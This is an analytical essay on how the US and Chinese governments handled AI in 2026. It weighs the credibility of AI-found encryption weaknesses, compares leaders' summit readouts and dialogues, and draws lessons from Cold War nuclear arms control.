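An alarm deserves more trust when outsiders can check it. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK result was easy to check because Anthropic could send anyone its code and let them watch it recover secret keys from a weaker version of the scheme. A small improvement to an attack on AES is harder to verify. Even if a computer has checked the proof, an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. The public has only the companies' and governments' word for the December findings.

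A claim's credibility also depends on who supports it and what they lose if people believe it. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, so a secret weakness in widely used encryption would be very valuable to it. It gave up some of that value by warning everyone to change their encryption, which suggests that it took the danger seriously and expected others to find the weakness soon. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their plans to convert their own systems to new encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, which they would be less likely to do if they were only advertising.

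The case that officials reasoned soundly about AI rests on demonstrated capabilities. In 2026 they were reacting to attacks that AI models had found and to tests in which models broke into simulated networks, whereas officials in 1958 extrapolated from a few test flights to hundreds of missiles that nobody had seen. Officials in 2026 also expected other developers to match these capabilities within months, and the measured gap between leading American and Chinese models supports that expectation.

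The best argument for threat inflation is that the demonstrations did not show a general break of modern encryption. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, and the companies' confirmation two days later still described only weaknesses. A weakness also loses its value once people replace the system that contains it. The findings helped an existing campaign, since security officials already wanted faster adoption of post-quantum encryption and an order earlier in 2026 had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, and Americans inferred that it had hundreds. Officials make a similar leap if they see that a model is good at finding flaws and conclude that AI will determine which state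 is strongest.

The evidence of 2026 justifies urgent work on computer security, which would be worth doing even if AI never changed the ranking of the great powers. It gives much less support to the claim that "whoever wins AI, wins", because whether that is true also depends on economic growth, armed forces and nuclear deterrence. An official who believes this claim could make it testable by stating in advance what a one-year lead should achieve by a given date, and what result would show that the lead had not mattered. The cryptography claims may be easier to settle. Once most organisations have replaced the affected systems, the companies will have little reason to keep their methods secret, and outside cryptographers will be able to judge how serious the weaknesses were.

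## What AI's place in talks between leaders shows

A government can easily call a technology decisive in a speech. Presidents have little time together, so the subjects they raise with each other may be better evidence of what their governments care about. The American and Chinese leaders met six times between November 2023 and November 2026, and at least one of the two governments mentioned AI after every meeting. This record may suggest, but does not prove, that AI has joined the few matters, such as nuclear weapons and Taiwan, that govern relations between great powers.

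Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that President Trump would put AI at the forefront of his talks with Xi Jinping, "a first that highlights the technology's strategic heft". President Biden and Xi had already discussed AI, so only its prominence was new. Chen also wrote that substantive commitments were unlikely. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai later made the milder claim that the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue between the two countries.

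The inference holds only if leaders discuss AI whenever they meet, and if the subjects they discuss that often are the ones that shape relations between their countries.

### Six meetings in three years

The main evidence is in readouts, the accounts of a diplomatic meeting that each government publishes.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | AI risks, and talks between the governments | Talks between the governments |
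| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same |
| Busan, October 2025 | No mention of AI | AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No mention of AI | An exchange of views, and talks between the governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | The same |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" and human control over military decisions, both in spoken remarks | Safety risks and human control |

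China mentioned AI every time, but the American fact sheets on Busan and Beijing left it out. The omission after Beijing is more surprising, given what American officials had told Reuters beforehand. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers topics including aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths. Two days after it came out, a Chinese spokesperson said in response to a question that the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

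Whether a summit document mentions a subject does not show how important the subject was. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, points out that the same fact sheet left out Taiwan, which Xi had called the most important issue between the two countries. The fact sheet on the Washington summit, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), welcomed two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The accounts also differed on Iran and North Korea. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that the White House reported agreement on both, which Chinese statements did not confirm.

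The best evidence is a specific statement that appears in both governments' accounts, and one came from Washington. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same dialogue, month and channel. But the governments differed on the name. The White House said both leaders would now say "super intelligence", while Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" that day and Chinese accounts have kept doing so.

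The accounts from Shenzhen are less consistent. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that, back in Washington the next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

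If Bessent's account is right, the pledge goes well beyond the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But what the new pledge means depends on details that nobody has supplied. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each attack. If one approval is enough, an officer could launch a thousand autonomous drones with one order and still comply.

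None of these accounts includes how long the leaders spent on AI. The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour. If interpreting took half of that and the leaders split the rest equally among trade, farm goods, crime, Iran, Taiwan and AI, each subject got about five minutes.

A standing item is one that comes up by default, whoever is president and whether or not there is news about it. By that definition, AI has been a standing item for China since 2023. For the United States, the published record supports that description only since September 2026, and two consecutive meetings are weak evidence of a regular practice. Talks between officials have been even less regular.

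### The dialogue that keeps restarting

Biden and Xi's agreement at Woodside led to one meeting of officials, in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire ran US policy towards China on AI in Biden's National Security Council, so his account is one side's view. The governments did not meet to discuss AI again for 28 months.

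They then started almost from the beginning. In July 2026, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the consultant Paul Triolo expected the governments to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The talks took place in September during regular trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called them the "first dialogue" on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The description is accurate, but it can lead readers to overlook the earlier talks in Geneva.

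Both sides planned to cover more in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that there had been very little time in September. The account expected the next round to define serious risks and to settle which incidents each country must report, how fast, and what should happen if it doesn't. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

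UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the US-China talks on AI and said both governments had confirmed it. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, also described the round as due that month. But press coverage up to 5 December appears to contain no report that the talks took place.

That does not prove the governments cancelled or postponed it, because they could have met quietly. But the silence is odd, since China's commerce ministry had promptly reported similar meetings. It announced the first session of the new US–China Board of Trade within six days. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that a working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry described the meeting the next day. So far the two governments have been more open about their talks on beef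 and soybeans than about those on AI.

### How nuclear talks began

Leaders also achieved little when they first discussed nuclear weapons, the obvious comparison for AI. In July 1955 President Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders in Geneva and proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its military sites from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as a plan for spying. In 1958 the Americans, British and Soviets began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and they stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, three months after Khrushchev and Kennedy had met in Vienna and failed to agree on a ban.

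McGuire writes that nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union produced "zero substantive results" before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. That is a little too harsh, because both countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allowed inspections there. But neither had any plans that depended on Antarctica, and no agreement they had reached by 1962 limited their arsenals.

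During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Khrushchev later had an important reply read out on Moscow radio because that was faster than sending it through diplomats. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between their capitals. That August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

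The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. Each side could detect the other kinds of test from a distance, so a ban on those needed no inspectors.

Limits on the weapons themselves took much longer. In 1967 President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defences, but Kosygin refused. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were about to begin in 1968 when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson called them off. The talks opened under President Nixon in November 1969.

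In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty that allowed each country only two missile-defence sites. They also agreed to freeze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each country used satellites to check that the other was complying, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials met regularly to deal with complaints.

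The first summit on nuclear weapons came eight years before the test ban and seventeen years before SALT. American and Chinese leaders first discussed AI in 2023. On the same timetable, a modest treaty would follow in 2031 and a limit on the technology itself in 2040. There is no reason to expect AI to follow that timetable, but the comparison shows that three years is early to expect results.

### The crisis AI has not had

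McGuire argues that the Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a "visceral sense of responsibility" for preventing a catastrophe. He thinks China's lack of involvement in the crisis partly explains why its leaders are so suspicious of arms control. AI has not produced a comparable crisis. On this view, China has no strong reason to put safety ahead of catching up and will use any dialogue to seek better access to American technology.

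The release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 put pressure on the American and Chinese governments to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or an excuse to shut them out. They later began to worry that American companies might develop such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Despite this alarm, neither government had to consider that cities might be destroyed within days.

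China has been through a somewhat similar crisis. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. Kosygin tried to telephone Mao Zedong, but the Chinese operator refused to connect the call. Soviet officials later hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and that autumn much of the Chinese leadership left Beijing for fear of a surprise strike. The two countries held border talks but made no agreement on nuclear weapons. The episode weakens McGuire's claim about Chinese experience, though it supports his doubts about whether China would respond to a crisis with arms control. It also suggests that a channel for AI incidents could fail because one side doesn't answer. According to Chen, American officials complain that China often does not answer the existing military hotline.

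The Cuban crisis may be only part of the reason for the test ban. Negotiators had been working on a ban for years, and the public in many countries was frightened of radioactive fallout. The crisis made leaders willing to finish the work, and they could do so quickly because scientists and diplomats had already settled much of what a ban would involve. If that is right, a dull dialogue about how to define a serious AI incident could be very useful later, even if it achieves nothing by itself.

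McGuire thinks the United States could create the right conditions without waiting for a disaster. He would limit any dialogue strictly to safety and tighten export controls until the American lead grew from what he estimates is eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China might then accept limits on both countries because it would fear American AI more.

Nuclear history only partly supports this plan. The Soviet Union accepted the test ban in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads. But it had rejected international control in 1946, when the American lead was greatest, and it agreed to freeze launchers in 1972, once it had more long-range missiles than the United States. A rival that is behind may prefer to catch up before it accepts a freeze.

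Chen quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, as saying that Washington tends to see AI as a danger to contain, while Beijing sees containment as an attack on a general-purpose technology. If so, this is a more basic obstacle, because the two presidents could put AI on the agenda at every meeting and still have different subjects in mind.

### Fentanyl, soybeans and electricity

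Leaders also return repeatedly to subjects that nobody thinks will decide which state is strongest. Fentanyl, the drug behind most American overdose deaths in recent years, has come up at least as consistently as AI. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to set up a working group on narcotics. Trump and Xi made a deal on fentanyl at Busan, and the White House wanted to build on it in Beijing, although Heritage Foundation (2026) found no notable progress there. In September China reported new controls on two chemicals used to make the drug. Xi praised cooperation on narcotics again in Shenzhen.

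Soybeans have had nearly as prominent a place in the leaders' talks as AI. China promised to buy American soybeans in October 2025, and the May fact sheet added at least $17 billion a year of other farm goods. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers.

Fentanyl and farm purchases keep coming up for reasons that have little to do with the balance of power. Fentanyl kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, and no single meeting can solve the problem. Farm purchases are useful because they are easy to agree on. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says that leaders may want to start with something simple to show results, and that AI and chip controls are much more contentious.

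A technology can also change the ranking of great powers without being discussed at summits. Electricity helped American factories outproduce everyone else's, but national leaders did not meet to discuss who was ahead in it. The main international meeting on the subject, in Paris in 1881, brought together scientists, engineers and officials, who agreed on units such as the volt and the ampere.

Secrecy can keep even a weapon off the agenda when leaders meet. At Potsdam in July 1945, two weeks before Hiroshima, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin, whose spies had already told him about the bomb, said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

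Whether leaders regularly discuss a technology is therefore weak evidence of whether it is decisive. Suppose they regularly discuss 60 per cent of decisive technologies and 40 per cent of other prominent subjects. Someone who gave AI a 20 per cent chance of being decisive should raise that to about 27 per cent if leaders regularly discuss it, and lower it to about 14 per cent if they do not. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion would change only if leaders were much more selective about what they discuss, and the fact that they also discuss pandas suggests they are not.

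Frequent discussion between leaders can even be a sign that a subject lacks proper arrangements for handling it at lower levels. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough capacity that presidents need not step into every dispute. By that standard, if summits succeed on AI, the two presidents should need to discuss it less often.

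### Signs that would show more

Better evidence would be something governments do for decisive technologies but seldom for anything else. Four signs come close to meeting this standard. All four were present for nuclear weapons by the end of 1972, but not all of them are present for AI.

| Sign | Nuclear weapons, end of 1972 | AI, 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated officials | Yes | Partly |
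| Costly commitments to the rival | Yes | No |
| Verification | Yes | No |
| Talks that survive quarrels | Yes | Unclear |

The United States set up its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, a year before the Cuban missile crisis, whereas finance and trade officials run the AI dialogue. According to UDN, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September round. They are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva and can speak for their presidents, but neither runs an organisation that specialises in AI. Liu argues that a lasting institution is worth more than a list of purchases because it creates a "repeatable bargaining table". The two governments have formally had one for AI since September, but they may have used it only once.

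Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the Chinese and US militaries met twice in 2026 to review safety rules for ships and aircraft. A separate group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in early November. These groups deal with a serious danger, but encounters between ships will not decide which country is strongest. Assigning dedicated officials to a subject is therefore a better sign that governments consider it strategically decisive than mentioning it in the summary of a leaders' meeting, but it is still not a very strong one.

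Some commitments make a government give up something it wants, as when the Soviet Union and the United States both gave up missile defences they could have built. Biden and Xi's promise in Lima that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons required no such sacrifice, because no president wants to hand over that decision anyway. McGuire calls the promise a sensible step but doubts that the two countries would forgo the advantages of AI in any other military activity. The Shenzhen pledge could prove him wrong if it limited autonomous weapons in practice. Trump's "joint guardrails" could also come to require sacrifices, but in September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

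Both governments have given up far more to compete over AI than to cooperate on it. Washington announced its rule on rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump said after the summit that he would accept selling China no chips at all, and China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could buy. Each government is giving up money or computing power because it expects AI to matter. These sacrifices are stronger evidence of what the governments believe than anything they said to each other, and that evidence does not depend on the two presidents having met.

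Verification is the clearest gap. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen pledge. Monitoring would be hard because satellites, which can count missile silos, cannot show whether a person or a program chose a drone's target. The incident channel is more promising, since a hotline needs no inspectors, but its scope is still unclear, and neither country could easily tell whether the other had left an incident unreported.

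SALT also survived serious quarrels. Two weeks before the 1972 summit, Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, a North Vietnamese port that Soviet ships used. Brezhnev hosted him anyway, because both governments wanted the agreement. The AI talks have a poor record by comparison, having lapsed after Geneva and restarted under a new president. In November 2026 China threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, but Xi still met Trump two days later. If the officials' dialogue went ahead on 27 November, it would also have survived a quarrel, though a much smaller one.

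AI's low score is only weak evidence that it isn't decisive. Nuclear weapons would have scored just as badly in 1958, three years after the first Geneva summit, though they had already transformed relations between the great powers. Suppose rivals agree to verify limits on 40 per cent of decisive technologies and on 4 per cent of other things. If the United States and China agreed to such checks on AI, someone who had put its chance of being decisive at 20 per cent should raise that to about 71 per cent. If they didn't, the chance should fall only to about 14 per cent, because the failure might only mean that the talks were young or that the two governments distrusted each other.

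Even talks about nuclear weapons still often end with only a promise to keep talking. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time in Shenzhen, and KJZZ reports that they agreed only to continue discussing nuclear risks.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gives a good explanation for the lack of results in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but find it hard to act together because both have also declared AI valuable for global competition. The same was true of nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but never of fentanyl, since neither government thinks the drug would make it stronger. AI's resemblance to nuclear weapons in this respect is better evidence of its place in relations between great powers than the number of meetings at which it has come up.

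### The Manchester Compact

Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would also cover independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

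Britain has played this part before. It helped bring about the 1963 test ban, and in November 2023, two weeks before the Woodside meeting, it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park where the United States and China signed the same declaration. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1963, so signing the ban limited its own testing, but in AI it depends much more on persuading the two leading countries.

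Xi has endorsed human control of AI in general terms, and according to Bessent both presidents have endorsed it for military decisions. A compact that only repeated the principle would be easy to sign. Independent checks would be much harder to accept, because each country would have to let outsiders examine systems it regards as sources of national strength. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.
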